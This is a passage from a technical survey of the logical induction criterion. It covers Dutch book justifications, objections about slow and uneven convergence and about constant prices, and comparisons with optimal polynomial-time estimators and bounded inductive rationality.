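| Where the bettor's losses count | In logically possible worlds | In every world that propositional logic and the theorems so far leave open |

Under the criterion, the bettor who knows the 87,653rd digit of pi does not exploit the reasoner, because he wins 90 cents only once. But if the reasoner priced every such sentence about pi's digits at 10 cents forever, the bettor would win 90 cents again and again. The time limit on traders prevents him from computing only digits much further out.

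This choice of worlds exposes the bettor to some risk, since even a trader that buys only theorems can lose in plausible worlds until those theorems are proved. The choice resembles Hacking's proposal, but plausible worlds are not personally possible worlds. Peirce's law is true in every plausible world from the first day because it follows from propositional logic alone, so the student who doubts it would lose money from the start. The criterion permits her doubt for a different reason, which is that the doubt is temporary. She may misprice Peirce's law for any finite number of days, but if a fast program can write down an endless series of tautologies, she would have to learn to price the nth one close to a dollar by day n.

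Valuing shares in plausible worlds also avoids a problem with bets that nobody can settle. As "Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments" explains, a bookmaker who has bought φ and ψ separately and sold "φ or ψ" may have to pay out once somebody proves "φ or ψ", without collecting on either φ or ψ. If bets pay only on proof, the Dutch book argument therefore shows only that the price of "φ or ψ" shouldn't be lower than the sum of the other two. If traders' holdings are valued in plausible worlds, a share in φ and a share in not-φ are together worth a dollar, even if nobody ever settles φ.

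### One criterion and a list of older wishes

Garrabrant and colleagues also support the criterion by its consequences. They collected seventeen properties that people had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty, and their algorithm has twelve of them. They designed it to have only two, that it be computable and that nobody can run a Dutch book against it in practice, and the other ten follow. They compare this with the case for Bayesian probability, which also rests partly on the number of good properties that follow from the single rule against Dutch books.

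Many of the desired properties are old and came from people with different interests. In 1967, Leonard Savage discussed what probability one should give to a remote digit of pi. Rudolf Carnap, and many after him, wanted reasoners to avoid extreme probabilities for sentences without a proof or a disproof. Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1962 that someone who knows a thing should know that she knows it. The wish for a reasoner that trusts its own future conclusions goes back to David Hilbert's search for a logic that could prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible in its strong forms. None of these people had polynomial-time traders in mind, so they did not devise these properties to suit the criterion, although "Logical Induction" chose which ones to list.

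The short version of the paper explains why one criterion implies all ten properties. If a fast method can find a pattern and the prices don't reflect it, a trader can use the method to make money. This explanation supports inexploitability as a standard, but it would work for many other classes of trader, so it gives no special support to the choice of polynomial time. It also shows only that inexploitability is sufficient for the properties. A reasoner might have all ten and still be exploitable in some way that doesn't matter.

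Logical inductors fail to meet Haim Gaifman's 1964 condition that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a true general claim should become certain of it. Take the claim that no proof in PA, of any length, ends in a contradiction. PA can check all the proofs of any particular length, but if PA is consistent, it can't prove the general claim. By non-dogmatism, a logical inductor over PA then never becomes certain of the general claim, though it becomes certain of every instance. This is a weak objection to the criterion, because no computable method whose beliefs are coherent in the limit can satisfy Gaifman's condition. A stronger objection is that the algorithm doesn't run efficiently or decide what is worth thinking about, though a limited reasoner in particular would want it to do both.

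### No bookmaker, and bets one can refuse

Most people never meet a bookmaker looking for inconsistencies in their beliefs, and they could decline to bet if they did. Hájek compares the threat to the possibility of a painful death in Venice, which everyone who goes there faces but which gives them little reason to stay away. He also describes a mirror image of the Dutch book, which he calls a Czech book. The woman with the odd views on rain could sell both of her bets for $1.10 and be sure of a 10-cent profit. Hájek answers this second point by counting favourable bets as well as fair ones. Someone who prices rain and no rain at 50 cents each will also gladly sell the two bets for $1.10, and so can take the sure gain without being open to the sure loss.

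The usual reply to the objection about the missing bookmaker is that he only illustrates a defect that exists without him. Ramsey wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". The two bets on rain together amount to a dollar, but she values that dollar at $1.10 when it is split between them. Brad Armendt calls this divided-mind inconsistency.

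It is harder to show that someone who merely lacks a proof holds conflicting opinions. The encyclopedia article's example is a person who isn't fully confident of Fermat's Last Theorem, perhaps because she hasn't heard that anyone proved it. She has only one opinion about the theorem. Hájek adds that logically equivalent sentences are still distinct, and that failing to notice the equivalence may be an omission rather than an inconsistency.

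A defender of logical induction doesn't need to appeal to a divided mind. In the published algorithm, the reasoner simulates the traders as part of its own procedure to find patterns that its prices don't reflect. It therefore doesn't matter whether there are any real bookmakers, and the reasoner would gain nothing by refusing to trade with its own simulations. If a trader succeeds, the reasoner has failed to learn from a pattern over infinitely many cases, which seems to be a defect in its beliefs even if none of them contradicts another.

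### Losing money and believing badly

Practical irrationality is different from epistemic irrationality. In an example of David Christensen's, which appears in Hájek's survey, a police force tortures everyone who breaks the laws of probability. Breaking them would be foolish, but this wouldn't show that anything was wrong with the beliefs themselves. Betting prices also depend on things other than belief. Someone who needs a dollar for the bus home may sensibly accept terrible odds for a chance of getting it.

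Christensen's own repair, in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996) and later work, is that degrees of belief *sanction* certain bets as fair, whether or not anyone makes them. He considers a simple agent who values only money, and every dollar equally. If this agent's beliefs sanction bets that are logically guaranteed to lose, then according to Christensen the beliefs are defective, and would be equally defective in anyone else. The encyclopedia article objects that the example shows a defect only in the combination of the agent's beliefs and preferences.

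The market in logical induction is almost exactly a simple agent. Its prices are its beliefs by definition, it values each dollar equally, and it has no interests besides money. Its losses also measure error more directly than those in Ramsey's Dutch book argument. If 80 per cent of the sentences in some series are true and the market keeps pricing them at 30 cents, a trader who buys one share in each gains an average of 50 cents per share. The Dutch book argument gives no ground for criticising those prices if they obey the laws of probability, however inaccurate they are.

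For people, the link between prices and beliefs is looser. Wolfgang Schwarz points out in *Logical omniscience* that "credence" is a theoretical term. The evidence that humans aren't logically omniscient consists of behavior such as making a stupid move in chess, or miscounting one's change and complaining that it is wrong. Inferring prices from such evidence requires a further argument.

Another worry is that exploiting a market takes infinitely many bets. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Each further piece is worth eating, but Eve will be expelled from the Garden if she eats infinitely many of them. They conclude that a perfectly rational person can be open to an infinite Dutch book. No finite number of pieces harms Eve, but a trader that exploits a market has made more than a million dollars, in at least some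 plausible world, after finitely many trades. The criterion therefore doesn't depend on adding up infinitely many bets.

### How strong the bettor should be

Losing a bet on the weather to a meteorologist is not a sign of irrationality. Defenders of the Dutch book argument can accept this, because a Dutch book makes money for the bookmaker whatever the weather, whereas the meteorologist's bet wins only in the weather he knows is coming. Hájek makes this distinction by noting that even a bookmaker who knew every outcome could take people's money only in the actual circumstances.

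The distinction doesn't work for logical facts. The bettor who has calculated the digit of pi wins in every logically possible world, but only because he has more information, like the meteorologist. If losing to the meteorologist proves nothing, neither does losing to this bettor. So the argument should use a bettor who knows no more logic than the reasoner, and "Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments" suggests a bookmaker who is "equally logically ignorant". But this restriction is hard to keep. To show how prices should change when the search finds something new, the post has to let the bookmaker learn things the reasoner doesn't know. It admits that the only justifications are that the argument needs this step and that the resulting requirement still seems possible to meet.

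Limiting traders to polynomial time excludes the better-informed bettor too, but it excludes much more. A logical inductor has to compute more than any of its traders. With the computation the published algorithm uses to set prices on day n, a reasoner could often calculate the digit of pi at position 2ⁿ, yet the criterion may let her treat these digits as random forever.

That could be a fault if, as Pettigrew holds, rationality means doing one's best with limited resources. He uses a 1967 theorem of Good's to say when logical ignorance deserves criticism. The theorem implies that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. If an answer matters and the reasoner could have worked it out with little effort, her ignorance can be criticized even though no world she has ruled out counts against her price. Some logical inductors would fail this test.

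A reasoner limited to polynomial time can't satisfy the criterion, because some of the traders could run her program and bet against her. Only a reasoner with more computing power than the traders can satisfy it, and for her it is a lenient standard.

The simplest defense is that the criterion is a minimum. Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that it captures "a portion of" good reasoning about logical facts, and it allows an inductor to calculate the digit at position 2ⁿ. One could require a reasoner with more computing time to withstand a larger class of traders. But no computable reasoner can withstand every trader that can run its program, so the reasoner must have more computing power than the traders, and the dispute is over how much more. Oracle induction removes this difference only by giving both sides a device that doesn't exist.

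A second answer is that the comparison is unfair because the market must price many sentences at once, while a trader can spend all its time on one. This explains only part of the gap, because for sentences about the market's own prices, computing even a single price takes more than polynomial time.

A defender can treat the criterion as an ideal for a reasoner with only polynomial time, much as philosophers treat full coherence as a requirement on ideal agents. The criterion is more modest than full coherence because some program meets it, whereas no program can give every theorem of arithmetic probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0. The defender should concede, as Garrabrant and colleagues do, that their algorithm doesn't use its resources efficiently. Inexploitability applies to the prices a reasoner posts, given a stated set of bettors, and doesn't settle whether she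 used her computing time well to reach them.

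## The objections that inexploitability is too weak or too strong

The logical induction criterion depends only on whether each trader's profit at limited risk stays finite. Some critics think this constrains the prices on any particular day too little. Others think it is too strict, because some price lists that look reasonable fail it, including the one to which a logical inductor converges.

### No day by which every trader has failed

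The blogger nostalgebraist raised the first objection in a Tumblr post and defended it on a research forum, where he appears as IAFF User 240. He criticizes the definition of exploitation, which requires a logical inductor to correct every exploitable flaw in its prices eventually but doesn't limit how long that takes. He doesn't dispute the theorems, and he isn't complaining that the algorithm is slow.

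The theorem that provable sentences get prices near 1 in a timely manner uses a separate trader for each sequence of sentences and each tolerance ε. For each trader, there is a day by which the market has learned that sequence to within ε. But there are infinitely many traders, so there may be no day by which the market has learned all the sequences. This is pointwise convergence, as opposed to uniform convergence. nostalgebraist concludes that knowing a market is a logical inductor gives him no information about how it performs at any given time.

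The published algorithm behaves this way too. On day n, its TradingFirm combines only the first n traders on the list, and the infinitely many others have had no effect yet. If the list ended at the billionth trader, the proof that the market is a logical inductor would no longer work, but the market's prices would be the same for the first billion days, or about 2.7 million years.

Conversely, replacing every price on a logical inductor's first billion days with 0 leaves it a logical inductor. If some trader exploited the altered market, a second trader could make no trades for the first billion days and then copy the first, reading all the early prices as 0. Their holdings would differ only by the first trader's early bets, whose value is bounded, so the second trader would exploit the original market, which is impossible. The guarantee can therefore hold even when all the prices that people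 will live to see are worthless, and changes to later prices alone can remove it.

nostalgebraist compares the enumeration of traders to a bad way of solving an equation. Newton's method for the square root of 2 starts at 1 and repeatedly replaces x with the average of x and 2/x. It gives 3/2, then 17/12, then 577/408, which is off by about two millionths. Another method is to go through all the fractions in some order and keep the best one so far. This also gets as close as one likes in the end. But if it takes the fractions between 0 and 2 by increasing denominator, it needs about 100,000 of them to reach 577/408, and an unlucky order could put a trillion useless fractions first. Both methods converge, but nostalgebraist says the second is "just trolling you". The main theorem about logical inductors is equally tolerant, since it needs every trader to appear somewhere on the list and doesn't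 care if the first trillion places go to traders that bet on nonsense.

### Weighting the traders by simplicity

Vanessa Kosoy, whose theory of forecasting also has gamblers bet against a forecaster, answered that no method can learn everything by one fixed date. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the speed of learning depends on the initial probability of the true hypothesis. Two hypotheses that make the same predictions for the first million observations can't be told apart until after those observations. People also take longer to notice complicated patterns than simple ones.

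Another participant in the discussion showed why the most obvious uniform guarantee is impossible. It would require that after some day t, no trader could increase its wealth by more than 1 per cent. Whatever t is, on some later day there will be, say, a thousand mutually exclusive statements, one of them true, with nothing to favour any of them. The market prices each at about a tenth of a cent. A program can contain any finite fact, so the class includes a trader with the true statement built in, and that trader turns one dollar into a thousand.

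A market can instead limit how much each trader wins, without limiting when it wins. Kosoy pointed out that the construction already does this, and that one can choose the limits sensibly. As in Solomonoff's theory of prediction, one can give each trader a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the number of bits needed to write down its program and time limit. By the earlier calculation for TradingFirm, a trader that never loses as much as b dollars then wins less than 3·2^(ℓ+b) dollars from the day it joins the firm. For a trader with a 30-bit description and b = 1, this limit is about 6.4 billion dollars. If the trader gains at least 10 cents each time it exploits an error in the market's prices, it can do so at most 64 billion times. Learning theorists call this a mistake bound. The number is enormous, but a bound of this form holds for every trader, and it is smaller for traders that exploit simpler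 patterns.

The weights depend on the language the programs are written in. If translating from one language to another takes 100 bits, a trader's limit can change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Solomonoff's predictor, which has no time limit, depends only weakly on this choice. Kosoy didn't know whether two languages would give similar logical inductors. Time limits complicate the question because translation also changes running times.

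The two then argued about whether ordering by simplicity plays the same role in other fields. Someone who wants to fit a curve to data but doesn't know how complicated it should be can use Vladimir Vapnik's structural risk minimisation. This method sorts the possible curves into nested classes of increasing flexibility and picks a class by weighing fit against flexibility. nostalgebraist said that the method works in practice because of that ordering, although any order would do in the infinite limit. Kosoy replied that the ordering is outside information there too, and that it helps because most curves in the real world are fairly smooth. nostalgebraist had the better argument here, because in Vapnik's theory the formula for the error one is trying to reduce includes a class's flexibility. That gives a mathematical reason to try simple classes first, whereas no such formula is known for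 traders.

He accepted that a faster algorithm with a good ordering might work well, but thought its success would then be due to the ordering and the criterion would explain little. He thought the criterion could serve as a sanity check, but worried that an algorithm that does well in finite time might have to fail it. Kosoy conceded that nobody had yet proved or even formulated a stronger property, and defended the theorem as a first step that was hard to prove. That description seems fair. The objection succeeds against the criterion, which doesn't mention weights, but is much weaker against the algorithm.

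Alex Mennen raised a doubt that weights don't answer, which is whether these asymptotic theorems will lead to a practical method, as such theorems often do. No computable function bounds the time that a logical inductor's prices take to settle, so Mennen thinks that even an efficient approximation would never run for enough days for its prices to be trusted. The theorems about timely prices apply before the prices settle, but they too guarantee only that a pattern holds eventually.

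### What a larger class of traders would repair

A larger class of traders does remove some errors. In *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, the weaker inductor could stay near 50 cents forever on sentences about its own prices. The stronger inductor learns to price these sentences correctly because its class includes traders with enough time to work out which of the sentences are true.

A larger class of traders doesn't give a date by which prices must be reliable, though. By day one million, the stronger market's algorithm has also considered only the first million traders on its list, and setting its first billion days of prices to 0 would not break its criterion. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows that an ordinary inductor can be turned into an exponential-time one by keeping its prices unchanged on a sparse set of days and discarding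 the rest. Only four of the first billion days are kept, and the stronger guarantee is consistent with any prices on those four days and on the rest of the first billion.

Shrinking the class helps more. If the class is finite, the largest limit on any one trader's winnings applies to all of them. Kosoy noted that a smaller class keeps its guarantee for the traders still in it. If it includes the trader for a given sequence of theorems and a given ε, the market still learns to price that sequence to within ε. nostalgebraist replied that the paper proves infinitely many properties and a finite class keeps only finitely many of them, so one would have to work out again which ones survive. Anyone who wants good prices by a certain day has to decide which patterns matter most, and choosing between polynomial and exponential time doesn't settle that.

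### Why constant prices fail

The second objection starts from a short proof by the forum author Diffractor. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that a market whose prices never change can't meet the criterion, whatever the prices are.

The proof needs sentences that the theory leaves completely open, so it uses symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … that stand for bits and don't appear in the axioms. For every length m, there are 2ᵐ sentences of the form "the first m bits are σ", and exactly one of them is true in any plausible world. Their prices must add up to a dollar, because otherwise a trader could make a sure profit every day by buying or selling the whole set.

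The trader takes the strings in order of length, one a day. Each day it sells the shares it bought the day before and spends a dollar on that day's sentence. Since the prices are constant, the sale returns what the shares cost, and the trader's net worth never falls below −1 dollar. There are 1,024 strings of ten bits, so the sentence for at least one of them costs no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar. When the trader reaches that sentence, its dollar buys at least 1,024 shares, and in a plausible world where the sentence is true, the trader is ahead by at least 1,023 dollars.

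| Length of string | Number of sentences | Days | Cheapest sentence costs at most | Net worth if that sentence is true, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 to 2 | 1/2 dollar | 1 dollar |
| 2 | 4 | 3 to 6 | 1/4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 to 14 | 1/8 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 to 2,046 | 1/1,024 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 to 2,097,150 | 1/1,048,576 | 1,048,575 |

The last column has no upper bound, so the trader exploits the market. The gains can also grow without bound in a single world. That world's first bit is the one with the lower price, and each later bit is whichever gives the string with the lower price. The price at least halves at every step, and the trader's net worth in that world eventually exceeds any bound.

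To spend exactly a dollar at price P, a trader must order 1/P shares, but its formulas may not divide by anything less than 1. For a string of length m, the trader can instead order 4ᵐ/max(1, 4ᵐP) shares. This equals 1/P unless the price is below 4⁻ᵐ, in which case it equals 4ᵐ. Those 4ᵐ shares cost less than a dollar and are still more than the argument needs.

Diffractor's own version works inside Peano arithmetic without new symbols and builds the bits from unprovable statements about consistency. A reader pointed out an error in a comment on the post. If the first bit stands for the consistency of PA and the second for the consistency of PA with that claim added as an axiom, the second can't be true while the first is false. Some strings then describe no possible world, and the cheapest sentence might be one of those and pay nobody. The reader fixes this by using self-referential sentences,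 chosen so that every combination of truth values is possible.

By the convergence theorem, a logical inductor's prices tend to a fixed list P∞. Diffractor's trader would exploit a market that posted P∞ every day from the start. Over PA no program can compute P∞, so such a market doesn't meet the official definition. But the trader would still exploit P∞ if an oracle supplied it, because a trader's order contains only symbols for the prices. Restricting the criterion to a smaller class of traders wouldn't prevent this either, because on day n the trader only writes out a string of about log₂ n bits, which is far less work than polynomial time allows.

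The same trader loses unlimited sums against an actual logical inductor. If its losses were bounded, its gains would have to be bounded too, because it can't exploit the market. Its dollar would then never buy very many shares, so each sentence would cost more than some fixed amount, perhaps a cent, on the day the trader bought it. A second trader could then sell one share of each sentence on that day. From the strings of 20 bits it would collect at least $10,485 and pay out $1, and it would make even more from longer strings, so it would exploit the market. A logical inductor must therefore keep raising the prices of these sentences when the first trader buys and lowering them again when it sells. Diffractor concludes that the criterion restricts "the dance of the traders" on the way to the limit more than it restricts the limit.

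One forum reader gave up on logical induction because of this, while a researcher who has worked on the criterion found it puzzling but far from damning. He thought it conflicted with the intuition that a reasoner's changes of mind should lead towards a best final state, but pointed out that logical inductors satisfy that intuition in another way, by coming to trust their later opinions more than their current ones.

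### Which profits should count

Diffractor's post divides the proofs in "Logical Induction" into those where a trader gains in every plausible world because the prices contradict each other, and those where it gains in some world because the market has priced a sentence too low. The constant market fails only in the second way, and the post suggests two ways to relax that part of the definition.

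The first option is to count a trader's profit only if it is unlimited in a set of worlds with positive measure, where a measure assigns weights to sets of worlds. The world in which the cheaper bit always comes next has no finite description, because if a program could list its bits, a theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues would keep an inductor's limit prices for all its initial strings above some fixed positive number, and those prices could not keep halving. It may be unreasonable to reject a market because it loses in a world that nobody can specify.

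Requiring the trader's gains to occur on a set of worlds with positive measure isn't enough by itself. Suppose a constant market treats the bits as tosses of a fair coin, so that every string of m bits costs 2^(−m). Every infinite sequence of bits begins with exactly one string of each length, and the trader holds that string for one day. So in every world, the trader's net worth is 1,023 dollars on one of the days from 1,023 to 2,046 and over a million dollars on some later day. The set of all worlds has positive measure, so the fair-coin market still counts as exploited.

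The second suggestion is that the trader's net worth must tend to infinity, so that occasional peaks don't count. Diffractor's trader fails this test, because its net worth is −1 dollar on all but one of the 1,024 days it spends on strings of ten bits. But the comment that corrected the proof also argues that a different trader meets the stricter test against any constant market. In the fair-coin market, it would work like the trader that enforces non-dogmatism. It would spend a total of one dollar on one share of "b₁ is 1", one of "b₁ and b₂ are 1", and so on. In the world where every bit is 1, its net worth grows steadily without limit.

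In other constant markets, the price of that series may be too high. The trader has to search for sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … such that the price of "φ₁ and φ₂ and … and φₙ" is at most 2^(−n). It tries candidates from a list of all sentences. If a price is too high, it picks a new φₙ and sells every share that depended on the old one, getting its money back because the price hasn't moved. Its tests must be continuous in the prices, so it replaces a sharp cutoff at 2^(−n) with ramps that get steeper over time. The comment calls the remaining details routine but doesn't work them out, so this is a plausible sketch and not yet a proof.

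Adopting both suggestions would admit constant markets with coherent prices, if the worlds are weighted by the market's own prices. A share's price is then the average of what it pays, so on any day a trader's average net worth over all worlds is zero. A trader that never loses more than a dollar can therefore be 1,000 dollars ahead in at most 1/1,001 of the worlds by weight. Its net worth cannot tend to infinity in even 1 per cent of them, because it would eventually exceed that limit.

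This solution no longer guarantees non-dogmatism. A market could let the price of an irrefutable sentence fall to zero. The worlds in which the sentence is true would then have no weight, so traders who profit only in those worlds would no longer count as exploiting the market. Keeping non-dogmatism would require a measure from another source, and that choice would need defending along with the choice of the class of traders.

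### A weaker criterion that remains unpublished

There may be a better way to weaken the criterion. The researcher who found the result puzzling said, in reply to a reader who had called it troubling in June 2021, that he had done unpublished work on a weaker criterion that constant prices can satisfy. He credited Sam Eisenstat with most of the proof of a theorem relating the two criteria. By this theorem, if a rule for turning the history of a deductive process into prices meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process, it also meets the original criterion for every deductive process. The rule need not be computable, so this differs from the claim that the two criteria agree on all computable markets.

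A constant price list can't be such a rule, because it ignores the history. Whatever fixed price it gives b₁, it fails either against a deductive process that outputs b₁ or against one that outputs its negation, just as the market that always priced "1+1=2" at 50 cents failed. P∞ looks like a good reasoner only to someone who already knows which theorems are coming. The researcher thinks this replaces induction with foreknowledge, and that the paper should have required from the beginning that a reasoner succeed for every deductive process. The published algorithm meets this requirement, since it takes any deductive process as input and works for all of them.

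If the theorem holds, Diffractor's objection does little to undermine the criterion, because the strict and relaxed standards are equivalent for reasoners that learn from whatever theorems appear. But the researcher stated the theorem from memory and warned that it might need further technical assumptions. He didn't define the weaker criterion in his reply, and when a reader later asked whether anyone had written it up, he said he hadn't yet.

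## Other standards for limited reasoners

Several researchers have proposed standards for limited reasoners that don't require prices that no trader can exploit, and a single question is enough to compare them. Someone picks ten secret strings, applies to each a cryptographic function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and publishes the outputs. Each string has a hidden bit that no polynomial-time program can guess from the published output noticeably better than by tossing a coin. The ten hidden bits form a binary number between 0 and 1,023, and the question is whether that number is below 717.

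The published outputs determine the answer, because no two secrets share an output. But to a reasoner with only polynomial time, the answer looks like a coin toss that comes up "yes" 70 per cent of the time (717/1,024 is 0.7002). Nobody has proved that such functions exist, though much of cryptography assumes they do. If a logical inductor faces one such question a day, and no polynomial-time rule can select days with a different frequency of yeses, its price for "yes" should approach 0.7.

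### The smallest average error

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, judges a program by its squared error on a random question. Let x be a question of size k drawn from a fixed distribution, f(x) its answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and P(x) the program's estimate. P is an *optimal polynomial-time estimator* if it runs in polynomial time and, for every polynomial-time rival Q,

average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + ε(k),

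where ε(k) shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² and every other such power. The allowance ε(k) is there because a rival could store the answers to any finite number of questions. This standard therefore sets no date by which estimates must be good, and in that respect it is no stricter than the logical induction criterion.

In the example, a program that always answers q has an average squared error of 0.21 + (q − 0.7)², which is 0.21 for an answer of 0.7, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.30 for 1. To do better, a program would have to learn something about the hidden bits. If it could identify 30 per cent of the questions as having the answer yes, it could answer 1 to those and 0.57 to the rest, for an error of about 0.17. By assumption, no fast program can learn anything about the hidden bits, so the constant 0.7 is optimal. Kosoy proves the corresponding result for one hidden bit, where the best estimate is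 always 0.5, and the same reasoning extends to ten bits. The result limits how well any polynomial-time reasoner can do on these questions. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the theory of logical inductors provides no such upper bounds, and no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs.

Squared error is closely related to betting. A trader who buys S(x) shares of "yes" at the price P(x) gains (f(x) − P(x))·S(x). A second version of Kosoy's definition requires this gain to be negligible on average for every bounded polynomial-time S, which may depend on both the question and the estimate. If a trader who never orders more than one share gained an average of 10 cents per question, adding a tenth of the trader's order to each estimate would lower the average squared error by at least 0.01. An estimator whose error is nearly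 minimal therefore leaves traders almost nothing to gain, and the converse also holds. But these traders must profit on average over random questions of one size, whereas a trader in logical induction adds up gains over all days.

Optimal estimators are also calibrated, in the sense that Dawid required of weather forecasters. Among the questions with estimates between a and b, the proportion whose answer is yes lies between a and b, to within √(ε/α), where α is the share of all questions in that group. If ε is 0.0001, the margin is 0.02 for a group with a quarter of all questions and 0.1 for a group with a hundredth of them.

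No logical inductor runs in polynomial time, but the estimator that always answers 0.7 does almost no computation. A trader can easily predict its answers, but this doesn't help the trader, because the questions aren't about the estimator. If someone defined a problem to contradict the estimator, a slightly slower program could replace it, but a logical inductor can't be replaced in this way.

Other problems may have no obvious best estimate. Kosoy proves that every problem of this kind has an optimal estimator if programs receive *advice*, a short string that depends only on the size of the question and the time limit. The advice identifies the best program within certain limits on length and running time, and it may be uncomputable. The result needs a more lenient allowance for error, because another estimator with a larger polynomial limit might always do a little better. Suppose the best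 error starts at ¼ and the time limit is squared repeatedly. The error can't fall below zero, so fewer than 25 squarings can lower it by more than 0.01. The allowance may therefore be large at a few time limits as long as it is small at most of them, much as in the theorem about supersimulators.

For some problems the estimator doesn't need the uncomputable advice, because it can generate practice questions with known answers. In the example, it does this by choosing the secrets itself. It then tries every program up to a certain length l on l⁴ practice questions and uses the one with the smallest squared error. With l = 10, it tries 2,047 programs on 10,000 questions. This takes polynomial time because l grows only logarithmically with the size and the time limit.

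This standard fails when there is only one question of each size. For example, the question of size k might be to find the binary digit of pi at position 2ᵏ. For every k, either the program that always answers 0 or the program that always answers 1 has no error. An optimal estimator without advice must do nearly as well as both programs, so its error must tend to zero, which is impossible unless a fast program can compute the digits. A logical inductor can price these digits at one half, because it faces one sentence a day and its traders have to profit over many days.

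### Promises that an agent has to test

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, set a standard for choices instead of probabilities. In each round an agent picks an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* recommends an option in each round and promises a reward. The agent is rational relative to a set of hypotheses if it meets two conditions.

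- Its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it by following its recommendation in some rounds. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of (reward − promise) over those tests, must fall without limit as the agent goes on rejecting it.

Neither condition is very useful without the other. An agent can satisfy the first by always estimating 0, and the second by always estimating 1, since nothing can promise more than 1.

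Suppose that in each round the agent can take 60 cents for certain or a bet that pays a dollar if the answer to a new hidden-bit question is yes, and that 70 per cent of the answers are yes. One hypothesis recommends the 60 cents and promises 0.6. The payoff always matches the promise, so the agent's estimate must eventually stay at 0.6 or higher. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.69. If the agent can't tell which answers are yes, the bet beats this promise by 0.01 per test on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis. The same holds for promises of 0.699, 0.6999 and so on, so the agent's estimate tends to at least 0.7. Since the agent is not allowed to overestimate, it has to earn that much on average, which it can do only by taking the bet in nearly every round. If the certain payment were 80 cents, the agent would learn to take that, and it wouldn't need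 to estimate the probability of a yes.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis starts with zero wealth and bids the smaller of its promised reward and its current wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward, so a hypothesis that promises 0.9 for the bet loses about 20 cents each time it wins at that price, until it can no longer afford to bid so much. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which adds up to infinity over all rounds, so a run of bad luck can't exclude it permanently.

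The winners' combined wealth equals their allowances plus the agent's rewards minus its estimates. This wealth is never negative, so the total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance. If the ith hypothesis receives 1/(n·i²) dollars in round n, the average overestimation after 1,000 rounds is at most 1.2 cents. Logical inductors have no comparable guarantee for any particular day.

A hypothesis may, however, wait a very long time to be tested. If the first hypothesis keeps bidding 60 cents, the tenth needs that much wealth to win a round, and with this allowance it must wait more than 10²⁵ rounds. With an allowance of 1/(√n·i²), it waits about 940 rounds, but the bound on overestimation after 1,000 rounds rises to about 10 cents. The order of the hypotheses matters for the same reason as the order of the traders in the logical induction algorithm.

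The auction takes little compute compared with MarketMaker, which has to check prices against every combination of truth values. If each hypothesis takes about g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs about g(t)·q(t) steps, where q can grow arbitrarily slowly. The extra factor is necessary. If a hypothesis could take as many steps as the agent, it could run the agent's program, promise a reward of 1, and always recommend an option the agent wasn't going to choose, so the agent would never test it. This is a version of the argument about a market's own prices.

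The standard has a gap because the agent chooses when to test. An agent with enough computing power to reverse the function would know each answer in advance. It could take the 60 cents in almost every round and test the hypothesis that promises 0.69 only on rare occasions when the answer is no, so that every test records a loss. It would satisfy both conditions while earning 60 cents on average, although the bet pays 70 cents on average. The paper has a theorem about random rewards that rules this out by assuming that the rewards look random to the agent as well as to the hypotheses.

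Oesterheld and colleagues count only rewards the agent receives. The usual alternative in learning theory is to minimise *regret*, the difference between the reward the agent got and the reward another option would have given. Let p be the probability that the agent takes option A, and suppose that A gives a reward of ¼ + p/2 and B gives p/4 more than A. An agent that always takes A gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, because B would have given 1. An agent that always takes B gets 0.25 and has no regret. Minimising regret would therefore require the agent to get the lowest possible reward. Under the auction standard, an agent that decides without randomising learns to take A.

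The standard allows many outcomes when two such agents play against each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, they may settle on cooperation or on mutual defection. The standard also doesn't make an agent's opinions cohere as a logical inductor's prices do, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified standard would. They conjecture that one could build agents that meet the standard from logical inductors that sometimes choose at random.

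### Models that describe only part of the world

A hypothesis about an infinite sequence of observations usually has to assign a probability to every possible event. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, allows a hypothesis to leave most of these probabilities unspecified. For example, suppose the bits at even positions follow no pattern anyone can find, but each odd bit repeats the even bit before it. A forecaster should learn this repetition even if it learns nothing else about the sequence.

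An *incomplete model* is a convex set of probability distributions over sequences, so any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in it. The model is correct if the true distribution belongs to the set. For the repeating bits, the set contains every distribution in which the odd bits are copies. Another of Kosoy's examples is a noisy sensor that reports 0, 1 or 2 and gives a uniformly random reading 30 per cent of the time. Each of the three values therefore has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the sensor is measuring, and the model contains every distribution that meets this condition.

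Kosoy's main theorem is that for any countable set of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every correct model in the set. The forecasts need not converge to the true distribution. If one correct model describes the copying and another gives the frequency of 1s at even positions, the forecasts must come to agree with both.

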